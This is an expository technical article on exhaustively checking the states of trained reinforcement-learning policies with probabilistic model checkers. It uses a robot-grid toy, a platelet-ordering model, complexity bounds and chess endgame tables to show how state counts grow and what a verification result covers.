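# Checking every state of a learned policy, and what to do when there are too many states

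## What it means to check every state, and how many states there are

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer develops through training. It is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the current situation and outputs an action, such as a steering angle or a number of units to order. Most such policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores the results of actions over many trial runs and adjusts the network to raise the score. The finished network consists of thousands or millions of numerical weights, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about what the network will do in a situation that never came up during training.

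In a small task, a program can put the policy into every situation the task allows and record what it does, which gives exact results where testing would give estimates. Each quantity added to the description of a situation multiplies the number of situations, and at around ten quantities there are too many for any computer to check. "Every situation" needs to be defined first, because people use the phrase for sets that differ in size by factors of thousands.

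### A robot on a slippery floor

A robot crosses a floor of 25 square cells, arranged in five columns and five rows. Each cell is labelled (column, row), with rows counted from the bottom. The robot starts at (1,3), the middle of the left edge, and rolls one column to the right at every step. Before each step it chooses *up*, *straight* or *down*, which moves it up one row, keeps it in its row, or moves it down one row. The floor is slippery, so one time in ten the robot goes straight whatever it chose. A run ends when the robot falls into the pit at (4,3) or reaches column 5.

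A **state** is a complete description of the task at one moment, given as values of the state variables. Here there are two variables, column and row, so the task has dimension 2. The **policy** maps each state to an action. Suppose that training has produced a simple one: go up, unless already in the top row, in which case go straight. (It looks only at the current state. Policies that also remember earlier states need separate treatment, which comes later.)

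A **Markov decision process** (MDP) consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Once a policy π chooses the action in every state, the MDP becomes an **induced Markov chain**, in which the probability of moving from state s to state s' is the MDP's probability of reaching s' when action π(s) is taken in s. A **property** is the precise statement to check, such as "the probability of ending in the pit is below 1%".

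The check takes a few lines of arithmetic on this floor. The policy steers up from the start, so the robot reaches the pit only if it slips at (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3) in turn. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, so the property holds. This figure is exact, whereas test runs can only estimate it, and a hundred runs would most likely include no falls.

### One decision or a whole run

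The calculation above was a closed-loop check, because it followed the policy and the floor together over several steps. A single-decision check covers only which action the policy picks in given states, regardless of what happens next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls closed-loop checks "multi-step" and single-decision checks "step-wise", and defines both formally. In a single-decision check, the policy fails if some input in a set X produces an output in a set Y of forbidden outputs. In a closed-loop check, it fails if some run from a permitted start state ever enters an unsafe state. If the model includes chance, the closed-loop check becomes a bound on the probability of such a run.

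A policy can pass the single-decision check in every state and still fail the closed-loop property. Suppose the rule is "never choose a move that aims at the pit", and the policy goes straight everywhere except at (3,3), where the pit lies directly ahead and it steers up. This policy obeys the rule in all 25 cells. But from the start it takes the robot along the middle row to (3,3), where the robot tries to turn up and slips into the pit one time in ten. That is ten times the 1% that the property allows. The harm comes from the earlier decisions, which brought the robot to (3,3).

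The implication fails in the other direction too. The original policy, with its 0.1% risk, steers up at (3,2), directly toward the pit. This breaks the rule, but the policy still satisfies the closed-loop property because a robot that follows it from (1,3) never reaches (3,2).

The distinction matters to readers of verification reports because the tools are much better at checking single decisions. Marzari and colleagues describe single-decision tools as the most mature class. These tools are simpler to apply because they need only the network, whereas a closed-loop check also needs a model of the environment and takes more computation as the run gets longer. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at each step and still become unsafe as small errors compound over a long horizon. A policy reported as "verified in every state" may therefore have been checked only one decision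 at a time, with no check of what those decisions lead to.

### Three sets that go by the name "every state"

There are 25 possible combinations of column and row, one for each cell. From (1,3), the robot cannot reach the other four cells of column 1 or the top and bottom cells of column 2, however it steers. The remaining 19 states are each reachable under some sequence of actions. Under the policy that keeps steering up, the robot can visit only 11.

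The gaps are far wider in a realistic task. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained and checked a policy that decides how many platelets a regional blood bank should order each day. Platelets expire within about five days, so the bank has to avoid both shortage and waste. The state has eight variables: the day of the week (7 values), the stock in each of five age classes and the pending order (31 values each), and a flag for the phase of the day (2 values). This gives 7 × 31^6 × 2, or about 12.4 billion, combinations. Most of them can never occur. For instance, the ranges allow 30 units in every age class, but the ordering rule caps the total stock at 30. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states. This is probably the number reachable under some sequence of orders, since model checkers normally build a model outward from its start state. Under the trained policy, the chain that Gross built to compute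 the risk of running out of stock has 5,209 states, and the chain for the risk of a full store has 5,115. The counts differ because the construction skips states that cannot affect the property being checked.

| "Every state" means | Robot | Blood bank | What a clean result covers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of variable values | 25 | about 12.4 billion | Any start and any push, as long as the same variables and rules still describe the task | Changes that no variable describes, such as a second pit |
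| Every state reachable under some sequence of actions | 19 | 1,684,220 | Runs from the permitted starts, even if someone else takes the controls for a while | Starts or pushes that put the system where no sequence of actions leads |
| Every state reachable under this policy | 11 | 5,209 (stockout) | Runs from the permitted starts with this policy in control throughout | Any other start, any outside push, any retrained version of the policy |

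The smallest set is the right one for a question about ordinary operation. Gross reports a 2.9% probability of a stockout within 200 steps. For that model, the 5,209 states are enough to calculate this probability, and adding the other 1.7 million would not change it. But the figure doesn't show what the policy would order after a refrigerator fails and half the stock is thrown away, if that leaves the bank in a state outside the chain.

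If such a push moves the robot to (3,2), a cell it could have reached from the start by other actions, the policy drives it into the pit with probability 90%. At (2,1), which no sequence of actions reaches from the start, the probability is 81%. The 0.1% figure is correct, but it applies only to runs from the original start.

Checking all combinations avoids this gap, but it has drawbacks besides the computing time. Some of the failures it finds will be in states that cannot occur, and someone has to separate these from the rest. The model may not define what happens next for some combinations. Checking all combinations makes no sense when the input is a camera image, because almost every combination of pixel values is noise, and no one expects a driving policy to do well on noise.

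A checker who expects pushes can handle them with less work by adding them to the model, either as extra start states or as random events with a stated probability. If the robot can start anywhere in column 1, the same policy reaches all 25 cells. The risk from the worst start, (1,1), is 24.3%, so the check fails, which is the right result if those starts can really happen.

There is experimental evidence that learned policies fail just outside the states they usually visit. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) split the states of a task into those the trained policy visits, those it could visit but does not, and those that no policy reaches. (They count a state as visited only if its probability exceeds a small threshold. An exhaustive check must set that threshold to zero, because the failure may be in a rare state.)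 They rebuilt the Atari game *Amidar*, in which a player fills in line segments on a board while avoiding enemies, so they could edit the board before play. Then they trained deep Q-networks, the standard game-playing networks of the time, and changed one thing at a time.

In their lead example, they filled in one of the board's 88 segments before the start. If anything, this helps the player, who has less left to do, but the agent's score fell by an order of magnitude. When they filled in a few segments or moved the player to a random safe position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without completing a segment. The network's estimate of how well it would do was no use as a warning, because it was always too high in states the policy did not normally visit.

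Agents that had taken 50 random actions at the start of each training episode earned almost twice the reward in every edited condition. *Explore-Go* (2024) gives a theoretical argument for the same remedy. A policy that trains on more of the reachable states is less likely to rely on accidental cues, such as a background colour that happens to go with the right action, and so should do better even in states it could never have reached in training. That is a reason to expect improvement, but it does not justify applying the result of a completed check to states outside the checked set. The networks of 2018 were small and narrowly trained, and today's policies may well be less brittle, but how much less has to be measured in each case.

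### How fast the count grows

If each of d variables takes k values, there are k^d combinations. Suppose each variable takes ten values and a computer can run the policy on a million states per second. The table gives the time for one pass through all the states. It also gives the memory needed to store the chosen actions, at one byte per state, and an induced Markov chain, at 128 bytes per state. The 128 bytes are based on 16 bytes per transition and eight transitions per state, which is about the number per state in the blood bank's chain.

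| Variables (d) | States | Time | Memory, actions only | Memory, Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^3 | 1 millisecond | 1 kB | 128 kB |
| 6 | 10^6 | 1 second | 1 MB | 128 MB |
| 9 | 10^9 | 17 minutes | 1 GB | 128 GB |
| 12 | 10^12 | 12 days | 1 TB | 128 TB |
| 15 | 10^15 | 32 years | 1 PB | 128 PB |

A drone treated as a rigid body already has twelve variables: three coordinates of position, three of velocity, three angles and three rates of rotation. Modelling wind, a battery or a second drone would add more. Ten values per variable is also coarse, since it would divide a 100-metre flight corridor into 10-metre blocks. Doubling the resolution of all twelve variables multiplies the number of states by 2^12, or 4,096, and turns the twelve days into about 130 years.

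A single-decision check can discard each answer after comparing it with the rule, so time is its only limit in practice, and the work is easy to split among many machines. A closed-loop check has to keep the transitions, because the risk in one state depends on the risk in its successors. If it stores them one by one, it runs out of memory somewhere between nine and twelve variables, well before the run time becomes impractical.

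Faster hardware moves these limits very little. If each variable takes k values, a machine F times as fast can handle log F / log k more variables in the same time. A thousandfold speedup adds three variables at ten values each, or two at 31 values each, as in the blood bank's stock levels. At ten values each, a thousand machines can get through fifteen variables in twelve days, but eighteen would take them a thousand times as long.

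Richard Bellman met a version of this problem when he founded dynamic programming, the method of solving sequential decision problems by working backwards from the value of later states. Bellman (1954) considered listing all feasible policies and picking the best, and remarked on the "price of excessive dimensionality", where the dimensions came from the number of stages and choices. The better-known phrase, "the curse of dimensionality", followed in 1957.

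Two years later, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) gave the arithmetic in its present form in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*. A table over N variables with M values each needs M^N entries, and they observed that even M = 100 and N = 3, or one million entries, exceeded the memory of the machines of the day. They proposed to trade "additional computing time, which is expensive, for additional memory capacity, which does not exist". A large server today might hold 10^12 entries, a million times as many. With 100 values per variable, that is enough for six variables, about three more than in 1959.

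They avoided storing the table by approximating the function with a sum of polynomials and keeping only the coefficients. For five variables, their comparison had at most 3,003 coefficients, against 10^10 grid points. A neural network policy similarly uses a manageable set of weights to represent a rule, but on a larger scale, covering an enormous number of states. This compression makes the policy practical to store but no easier to check, since a compact formula can still give a different output at every one of those 10^10 points.

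Computer scientists encountered the same growth in model checking, the automatic examination of all the behaviour of a system. Model checking developed in the early 1980s around circuits and communication protocols, where many small components run side by side. Ten components with ten states each have up to 10^10 joint states, and the field calls this growth *state explosion*. The two names describe the same arithmetic, with components in place of coordinates, and Gross uses both for the blood bank.

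### What theory rules out

A better algorithm might in principle get the same answers without visiting so many states, except in some versions of the problem where mathematicians have proved this impossible.

The classic result concerns continuous states. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, considered tasks with n state variables and m control variables, all ranging from 0 to 1. Costs that arise t steps ahead count for γ^t of their face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm may ask for the cost or the transition probability density at any point it likes, and it must compute the best achievable long-run cost from every state to within an error ε. The only regularity it can count on is that costs and probabilities do not change faster than a fixed rate. In the worst case, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion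 to

(1 / ((1 − γ)²ε))^(2n+m).

With a fixed policy there is no control to choose, so the exponent becomes 2n. The factor of two arises because each transition probability depends on both the current state and the next.

The proof uses an adversary who can alter the task wherever the algorithm has not queried it. Divide the space of all such pairs into small cells of side δ, and suppose the algorithm has queried only a fraction of them. In the other cells, the adversary shifts a little probability from high-cost next states to low-cost ones, keeping each change small enough to respect the limit on the rate of change. In the hardest tasks, a system that reaches the low-cost states stays there for good, so these small shifts add up and lower the long-run cost by an amount of order δ/(1 − γ)². The algorithm gets the same data from the original and altered tasks, so it must give the same answer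 for both. If the two true costs differ by more than 2ε, that answer is off by more than ε for at least one of them. To prevent this, the algorithm has to make δ about as small as (1 − γ)²ε and query a fixed share of the cells, and the number of cells it must query is the bound. For a given number of variables, existing grid methods need at most a constant factor more queries than this.

Under the bound for a fixed policy, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of questions by 2^(2n), which is 64 for three variables, 4,096 for six and nearly 17 million for twelve. The bound covers the worst task in a broad class, and Chow and Tsitsiklis expect smaller exponents where the functions are smoother. It also concerns the cost from every state at once, which is more than a checker with a single start state needs. In the 1989 paper, they also claimed in passing that the bounds extend to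 finding a near-optimal policy. In their *Errata*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) conceded that their short argument does not prove this, though they still thought the claim most likely true. The bound for evaluating a fixed policy does not depend on that claim.

Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, replaced the grid with a random sample of states and proved that, for a class of tasks with finitely many actions, the sample size need only grow polynomially with the number of variables, d. Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, showed that this class is narrow, because all but about log(d) of the variables must behave almost like fresh, independent random numbers, unaffected by past states and actions.

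The reason is that the method assumes the probability density of the next state never exceeds some polynomial in d, the number of state variables. A density with no sharp peaks carries at most about log(d) of information in total about where the system will go, so it gives almost no information about nearly all of the variables. In a drone or a blood bank, each variable's next value depends closely on the present state, so the density has a sharp peak that a random sample of states will usually miss.

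For tasks with a finite list of states, any algorithm that computes the best values, randomized or not, has to look up a number of entries at least proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. A quantum computer could at best reduce this to roughly its square root. Since the square root of 10^24 is 10^12, an ideal quantum computer would at most double the number of variables we could handle.

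These bounds measure the work against the number of states, and standard algorithms solve MDPs in time polynomial in that number. But people don't write out 12.4 billion states. They describe a task by its variables and a few rules for updating them, so a task with d variables and k^d states may take only a page to describe. The problem is hard when the work is measured against the length of that description. Think of d yes-or-no variables as the memory of a small computer, and of the update rules, with the policy built in, as its program. Asking whether the system ever enters a bad state is then the same as asking whether an arbitrary program with that much memory ever prints a certain output. Complexity theorists call problems this hard PSPACE-complete, and they expect that no algorithm solves all of them in less than exponential time. Finding the best policy, rather than checking a given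 one, is EXPTIME-complete and provably takes exponential time in the worst case. These results don't count the work of analysing the network itself, which is hard even for one decision over one small region of states.

Worst-case theorems don't determine what happens in a particular case. The blood bank's policy visits about one in 2.4 million of the combinations its variables allow, and no formula in this section would have predicted that. The checker counts the visited states by starting from the first state and following the policy until it finds no new ones.

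## Enumerating the reachable states with a model checker

To follow a policy from state to state, a program needs the task written as an MDP. This is often done in the language of the model checker PRISM, which the model checker Storm also reads. A PRISM model declares each variable with its range and then lists commands. Each command has a condition on the variables, the name of an action, and the possible changes to their values, each with a probability.

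COOL-MC, the tool behind the blood bank's figures, connects a trained network to Storm. Gross introduced it in 2022 with Jansen, Junges and Pérez. The procedure is as follows:

1. Put the initial state on a list of states to visit.
2. Take a state off the list, pass its values to the network, and read off the action.
3. Look up which states can follow that action, and store each of them with its probability. Ignore all other actions.
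4. Add to the list every successor that has not come up before.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.
6. Solve a set of linear equations for the probability of reaching a bad state.

The first five steps build the induced Markov chain. They finish only if the number of reachable states is finite, and a single counter with no upper limit can make it infinite. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python library for Storm that guards against this with an adjustable size limit. If a chain hits the limit, counting every unexplored state as a failure still gives an upper bound on the failure probability, and counting them all as safe gives a lower bound.

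Two details of step 2 affect what the result covers. First, the network may pick an action that the model does not allow in that state. COOL-MC then substitutes the first allowed action in alphabetical order (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*). If the deployed controller takes the network's second choice instead, the check covers a different controller from the deployed one. Second, the network must receive its inputs in the same order and on the same scale as in operation.

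### Four states by hand

In the platelet study, Gross introduces the PRISM language with a task small enough to solve on paper. From state 0, action a0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to the goal with probability 0.3. Action a1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to failure with probability 0.6. State 1 has a single action, which leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to failure with probability 0.2. The run ends at the goal or at failure.

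Suppose the policy picks a0. The program starts at state 0 and stores the transitions to state 1 and the goal. It then visits state 1, stores the transitions to the goal and failure, and finds nothing further to explore. Write x₀ and x₁ for the probability of ever failing from states 0 and 1:

x₁ = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

x₀ = 0.7 × x₁ + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14

For a policy that picks a1, the second equation becomes x₀ = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68. Both policies reach all four states, so we can't tell which one is safer from the number of states.

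In a chain of any size, with P(s, s') for the probability of moving from s to s', the equations are:

- x(s) = 1 if s is a bad state
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to a bad state
- x(s) = Σ P(s, s') × x(s'), summed over all successors s', for every other state

The program has to find the states in the second group with a separate search before it does any arithmetic. Otherwise the equation for the goal, which leads only to itself, would be x = x, which any number solves.

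In the example, the equations can be solved one at a time because no run visits a state twice. Suppose instead that state 1 leads to the goal with probability 0.4, to failure with 0.1 and back to state 0 with 0.5. Under a0, x₀ = 0.7x₁ and x₁ = 0.1 + 0.5x₀. Each value now depends on the other, and solving the two equations together gives x₀ = 0.07 / 0.65, or about 0.108. For large chains, Storm typically starts from a guess and recomputes every value from its successors until the values barely change, which leaves a small numerical error.

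A time limit makes the calculation simpler. The probability of failing within k + 1 steps is the same weighted sum, taken over the successors' probabilities of failing within k steps. For the blood bank's limit of 200 steps, the program makes 200 passes over 41,987 transitions, or about 8.4 million multiplications, which takes a fraction of a second.

### Why the network's size does not matter

The program queries the policy for one action in each reachable state and never examines the network's weights. From then on, Storm works only with the chain. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) points out that two policies with the same chain are indistinguishable by their behaviour. The blood bank's policy has three layers of 256 neurons, but a lookup table with the same orders would get the same result. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement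 Learning Policies* (2025) applies the procedure to policies that run on quantum circuits, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models. The procedure requires a task with finitely many states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state.

A bigger network takes longer to evaluate each state, and these evaluations are part of building the chain, which is the slowest stage. In one of the 2022 benchmarks, Gross and colleagues needed 3,106 seconds to build a chain of a million states, or about 320 states per second, and 226 seconds to solve it. The running times in the earlier table assume a million states per second. At 320 per second, a billion states would take more than a month instead of 17 minutes. Computing the transitions takes part of that time, and passing states to the network in large batches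 should speed up the rest.

### Policies that choose at random

Many networks output a probability for each action, and the controller then draws one at random. For such a policy, the chain averages over the actions:

P(s, s') = Σ π(a | s) × P(s' | s, a), summed over all actions a

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. If the policy in the four-state task picks a0 nine times in ten, it moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67 and directly to failure with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The total failure probability is then 0.06 + 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.194.

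Following every action that a stochastic policy might take makes the chain larger. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) checked stochastic policies for three small games, once with every action of positive probability and once with only the most likely action in each state. In a game of avoiding two moving obstacles, the most likely actions led to 625 states and the full policy to 15,625, and the time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. In all three games, the full policy reached exactly as many states as the MDP has. Stochastic policy networks usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so the program has to follow all of them.

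Checking only the most likely action can give a completely wrong result. In *Crazy Climber*, a game of climbing a wall while objects fall, it gave a collision probability of 0, but the true value for the random policy was 1. That value does not show how soon a collision is likely, because the property had no time limit and even a very small chance of a wrong move at each step makes one nearly certain if the game goes on long enough.

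The version of the policy that is checked should be the one that will run in operation. The blood bank's 5,209 reachable states are for a policy that always places the same order in a given state. If the bank drew its orders at random from the network's probabilities, the number of reachable states could grow toward the full 1.7 million.

### What the blood bank's figures mean

Restricting the blood bank's model to the trained policy's actions cut the number of transitions from 20.4 million to about 42,000. Storm could still handle the full MDP, so Gross computed the lowest stockout probability that any ordering policy could achieve over 200 steps (100 days). It is about 3 × 10^-10, compared with 2.9% for the trained policy.

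That is a ratio of almost a hundred million, partly because of how the property defines a stockout. In Gross's model, the day's demand and the arrival of the pending order happen in a single step, and the store counts as empty only if nothing is left after both. On a weekday, a policy can rule out an empty store by ordering a single unit, even if demand exceeded the stock that day and patients went short. Some risk remains only at weekends, when the bank cannot order. The training penalised unmet demand and expired units, which is a different goal from never running empty. The 2.9% is correct for the property as written, but a hospital would probably also want the probability of unmet demand.

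Analyzing the chain also settles questions that simulation could not. Gross found that the policy never orders seven of the possible quantities, and that it first orders 19 units after an expected 4 × 10^8 steps, or about 550,000 years. In about half of all stockouts, the stock never falls below five units before it runs out, so an alarm triggered below five units would give no warning.

### When fixing the policy saves states

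In one task from the 2022 benchmarks, fixing the policy barely reduces the number of states. An agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid and has to avoid two obstacles that move at random. The MDP has 1,077,628 states, and the Markov chain under the trained policy has exactly 1,000,000, one for every combination of the agent's and obstacles' positions.

Some state variables depend on the policy's actions and have C combinations of values. The others change by chance alone and have E combinations, so the MDP has at most C × E states. The chance variables can reach all E combinations whatever the policy does, as long as the run does not end first. The chain therefore has at least E states, and fixing the policy can reduce the count by a factor of at most C. On the 10 × 10 grid, the agent's position and a yes-or-no variable that marks the end of a run give C = 200, and the obstacles' positions give E =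 10,000, so no policy can bring the chain much below 10,000 states.

The trained policy was far from that limit because it reacts to the obstacles. They move at random, so its path becomes random too, and in time it visits every cell with every arrangement of obstacles. In the small version that Gross and Spieker checked, by contrast, the agent apparently stayed in one cell. That version has 15,625 (5^6) states, but only 625 (5^4) are reached when the agent always takes its most likely action, and 625 is the number of arrangements of two obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid.

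The table shows how much fixing the policy saved in several tasks.

| Task | States in the MDP | States under the policy | Reduction factor | What chance decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood bank | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 323 | Daily demand |
| Stock trading | 14,760 | 130 | 114 | Price changes |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 34 | Where the next passenger appears |
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 1.08 | Movement of two obstacles |
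| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | 1 | The course of the illness |

Demand is random in the blood bank too, but the state includes only the stock, so a policy that keeps the stock within a narrow band also keeps the number of states small. Multiplying the ranges of the variables that change by chance alone gives a rough estimate of the number of states before anything is built. If that many states will not fit in memory, fixing the policy will not help.

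The number of transitions usually falls even when the number of states does not, because each state keeps one action instead of several. In the obstacle task, which has four actions, this cut the transitions from 118.6 million to 29.3 million. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the chain. The chain for an 11 × 11 grid also fitted in memory. At 12 × 12, the program spent 6,619 seconds building 2,985,984 states (12^6) and 89 million transitions, but the check then failed.

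At 16 bytes per transition, the chain itself would take only 1.4 GB, so the software must need several times that for working copies and overhead. Adding memory raises the feasible grid size only slowly, because the number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's width. A server with 1 TB has 128 times as much memory, but it could handle a grid of only about 24 × 24.

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), fixing the policy did not reduce the number of reachable states. The study used a public model of intensive care based on about 17,000 patient records. The model groups patients' conditions into 716 states and offers 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Every state remains reachable under the trained policy because patients can arrive in many conditions and their illness can take many courses. Fixing the policy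 reduced only the number of transitions, from 112,821 to 35,045.

Under this policy, 87.51% of patients survive, the highest rate any policy can achieve in the model. The worst policy would achieve 63.3%. The optimal result is expected because the network first learned to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed, and a filter then replaced every suboptimal action during further training.

This check covered every state of the model but very few of the network's possible inputs. The network takes 47 measurements, and the program tried it on one average patient for each of the 716 states, while real patients fall between these averages. Gross also measured which inputs the policy relies on, and in 93.4% of the states the most important was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The policy may have learned to continue whatever treatment the patient was already getting. That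 is optimal for the 716 average patients, but it could be the wrong choice for a patient whose condition has just changed.

### Storing and merging states

Model checkers have several standard methods for handling a large state space. Engineers developed these methods for circuits and protocols, which follow regular rules. A neural policy adds a rule that may not be regular, so each method needs to be reassessed.

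**Binary decision diagrams** store a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the variables, keeping only one copy of any identical parts. Storm uses a version that also stores probabilities. In Volk and colleagues' example, a children's board game about picking fruit, 88 nodes represent 22,469 states and 946 nodes represent 44,954 transitions.

The method can cover far more states in a game with simple rules. Connect Four has about 4.53 × 10^12 positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a program that used decision diagrams to work out whether each position is won, drawn or lost. The program ran for 47 hours and used 128 GB of memory. The resulting table takes up 89.6 GB, or one byte for about fifty positions.

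A neural policy can undo this compression. For example, a policy might add up ten variables, each between 0 and 9, and brake if the total exceeds some threshold. After the first five variables, the diagram has to distinguish at most 46 subtotals. If the policy first multiplies each variable by its own irregular weight, as a trained neuron does, there can be 100,000 different subtotals at the same point, and the diagram may need a separate node for nearly all of them. The direct way to build the diagram is also slow, because it runs the network on every state, which takes as long as plain enumeration.

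Bisimulation merges states that have the same future for the property being checked. It shrank the fruit game's model by 95%. It also works with a neural policy if the program applies it to the finished chain, whose transitions already include the policy's choices. But the program has to build that chain first, so bisimulation shortens only the solving, which was the quick part in the 2022 benchmarks.

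**Symmetry reduction** merges states that are mirror images or rearrangements of each other. The robot's slippery floor is symmetric about its middle row. Swapping top with bottom and *up* with *down* leaves the task unchanged, so 15 cells could represent all 25. But the policy that always steers up is not symmetric. It drives the robot into the pit with probability 90% at (3,2) and probability zero at the mirror image, (3,4). A program that merged these two cells would give the wrong probability for at least one of them.

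The reduction is valid only if the policy picks mirrored actions in mirrored states, and ordinary training does not guarantee this. Testing it in every state takes as many queries as the reduction was meant to save, so it is better to build the symmetry into the policy. In the obstacle task, a small routine could sort the two obstacles by position before passing them to the network. Swapping the obstacles would then not change the policy's action, and the 10 × 10 grid would have 505,000 distinct states instead of a million. The deployed controller must also include this routine.

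**Partial-order reduction** applies when several components take steps in an unspecified order and the order does not affect the outcome. If ten components take one step each, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of which have moved and which have not. A program that follows a single order visits only 11 of them. The order can matter if a policy reads these variables along the way, because it may act differently depending on which component moved first. The reduction remains valid for steps that all finish before the policy's next decision, if the property does not depend on what happens in between. It does not help with a chain like the blood bank's, where the order is already fixed.

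### Learned players against complete endgame tables

In chess endgames, a checker can compare a learned policy with a known correct answer in every position. A program finds these answers by working backwards from checkmate, a method called retrograde analysis. It first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. A position is then won if some move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. The program repeats these two rules until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists Bellman among the first to propose tables of these answers, which now cover all chess positions with up to seven pieces.

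Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used the tables to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. The program combines a network that suggests moves with a search that looks ahead. In the endgames they studied, they checked every distinct three- or four-piece position except those where every move leads to the same result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table shows some of the results for the stronger of two networks.

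| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against bare king | 24,692 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against bare king | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| All six four-piece endgames | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 |

With a search of 400 simulations, Leela made a mistake in about one four-piece position in 29,000. The network without search generally did worst on the rarer kinds of position, which a random sample would also tend to miss. For example, only 3.4% of queen-against-rook positions are draws, and it misplayed 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. *Impartial Games* (2022) adds that Leela often misjudges positions in which having to move is a disadvantage, and these are common in endgames.

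Haque and colleagues tested one position from each set of mirror images and rotations. This is sound for the table of correct answers, but they also assumed that Leela plays equally well in every position in a set, and left checking that for future work. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests this directly by applying board symmetries to 200,000 positions without pawns and measuring how much Leela's evaluation changes.

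A result of this kind holds only for the weights that were checked. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, tested a different Leela network without search. In the endgame of a queen against a bare king, it chose a move that gave up the win in 173 of 18,081 winning positions, while the stronger of Haque and colleagues' two networks made no mistakes in that endgame. Sadmine and colleagues could check only 1% of the positions in their five-piece endgames, because each endgame has roughly 100 to 160 million.

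Good results in complete games don't show that a policy plays correctly from every position. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained networks to play Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular board and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. One version, which had a solver's answers as extra training data, made no mistakes in 60 games against itself on a 10 × 11 board. When they started it from random positions, it chose a best move in only 29 of 35.

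Checking moves one at a time has the opposite weakness, because a policy can score perfectly and still not win. A player with a rook against a bare king can keep a forced win available on every move and never deliver checkmate. Haque and colleagues note that they did not test for this.

A policy can pick an optimal action in nearly every state and still be certain to fail. In the weight-writing study, Gross had language models set the weights of small networks that drive a taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than four units of fuel. One network picked an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met this requirement with probability 0. Two others, which only had to complete the jobs, picked an optimal action in 39% of the states and succeeded with certainty. Nearly all their errors were in states that the taxi never visits, while the first network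 made at least one error on the taxi's route. Gross also tested six policies on a three-job task after they had completed two jobs with certainty, and two of the six failed every time. The first check had not covered the new states, in which two jobs are already done.

In a game, a closed-loop check must also allow for every move the opponent might make. The program fixes the policy's moves, leaves the opponent's moves open, and checks whether any defence escapes. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports such a check for a network that follows a set of hand-derived rules, covering all 175,168 legal positions with king and rook against king. The network forced mate from 61.79% of the positions against one opponent that always plays the best defence according to the tables, but from only 8.66% against every possible defence. The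 defence that escapes this network is often different from the one that holds out longest against a perfect attacker.

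## Dividing a continuous state space into a grid

Enumeration needs a finite list of states that is short enough to check. Most physical tasks don't have one, because variables such as altitude, speed and angle are continuous. A computer typically stores each variable as one of about four billion numbers, which makes the list finite, but two variables already have more than 10^19 combinations. The obvious shortcut is to lay a grid over the state space, run the policy at every grid point and check the actions.

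Checking only the grid points proves nothing about the states between them. Most of the networks in this section consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, written relu(x) = max(0, x). Three of these neurons are enough to cause a failure that the check misses. The sum relu(x − 0.54) − 2 × relu(x − 0.55) + relu(x − 0.56) is zero everywhere except for a spike between 0.54 and 0.56. A large weight in the next layer can make that spike high enough to change the action, but the change falls between the neighboring grid points at 0.5 and 0.6.

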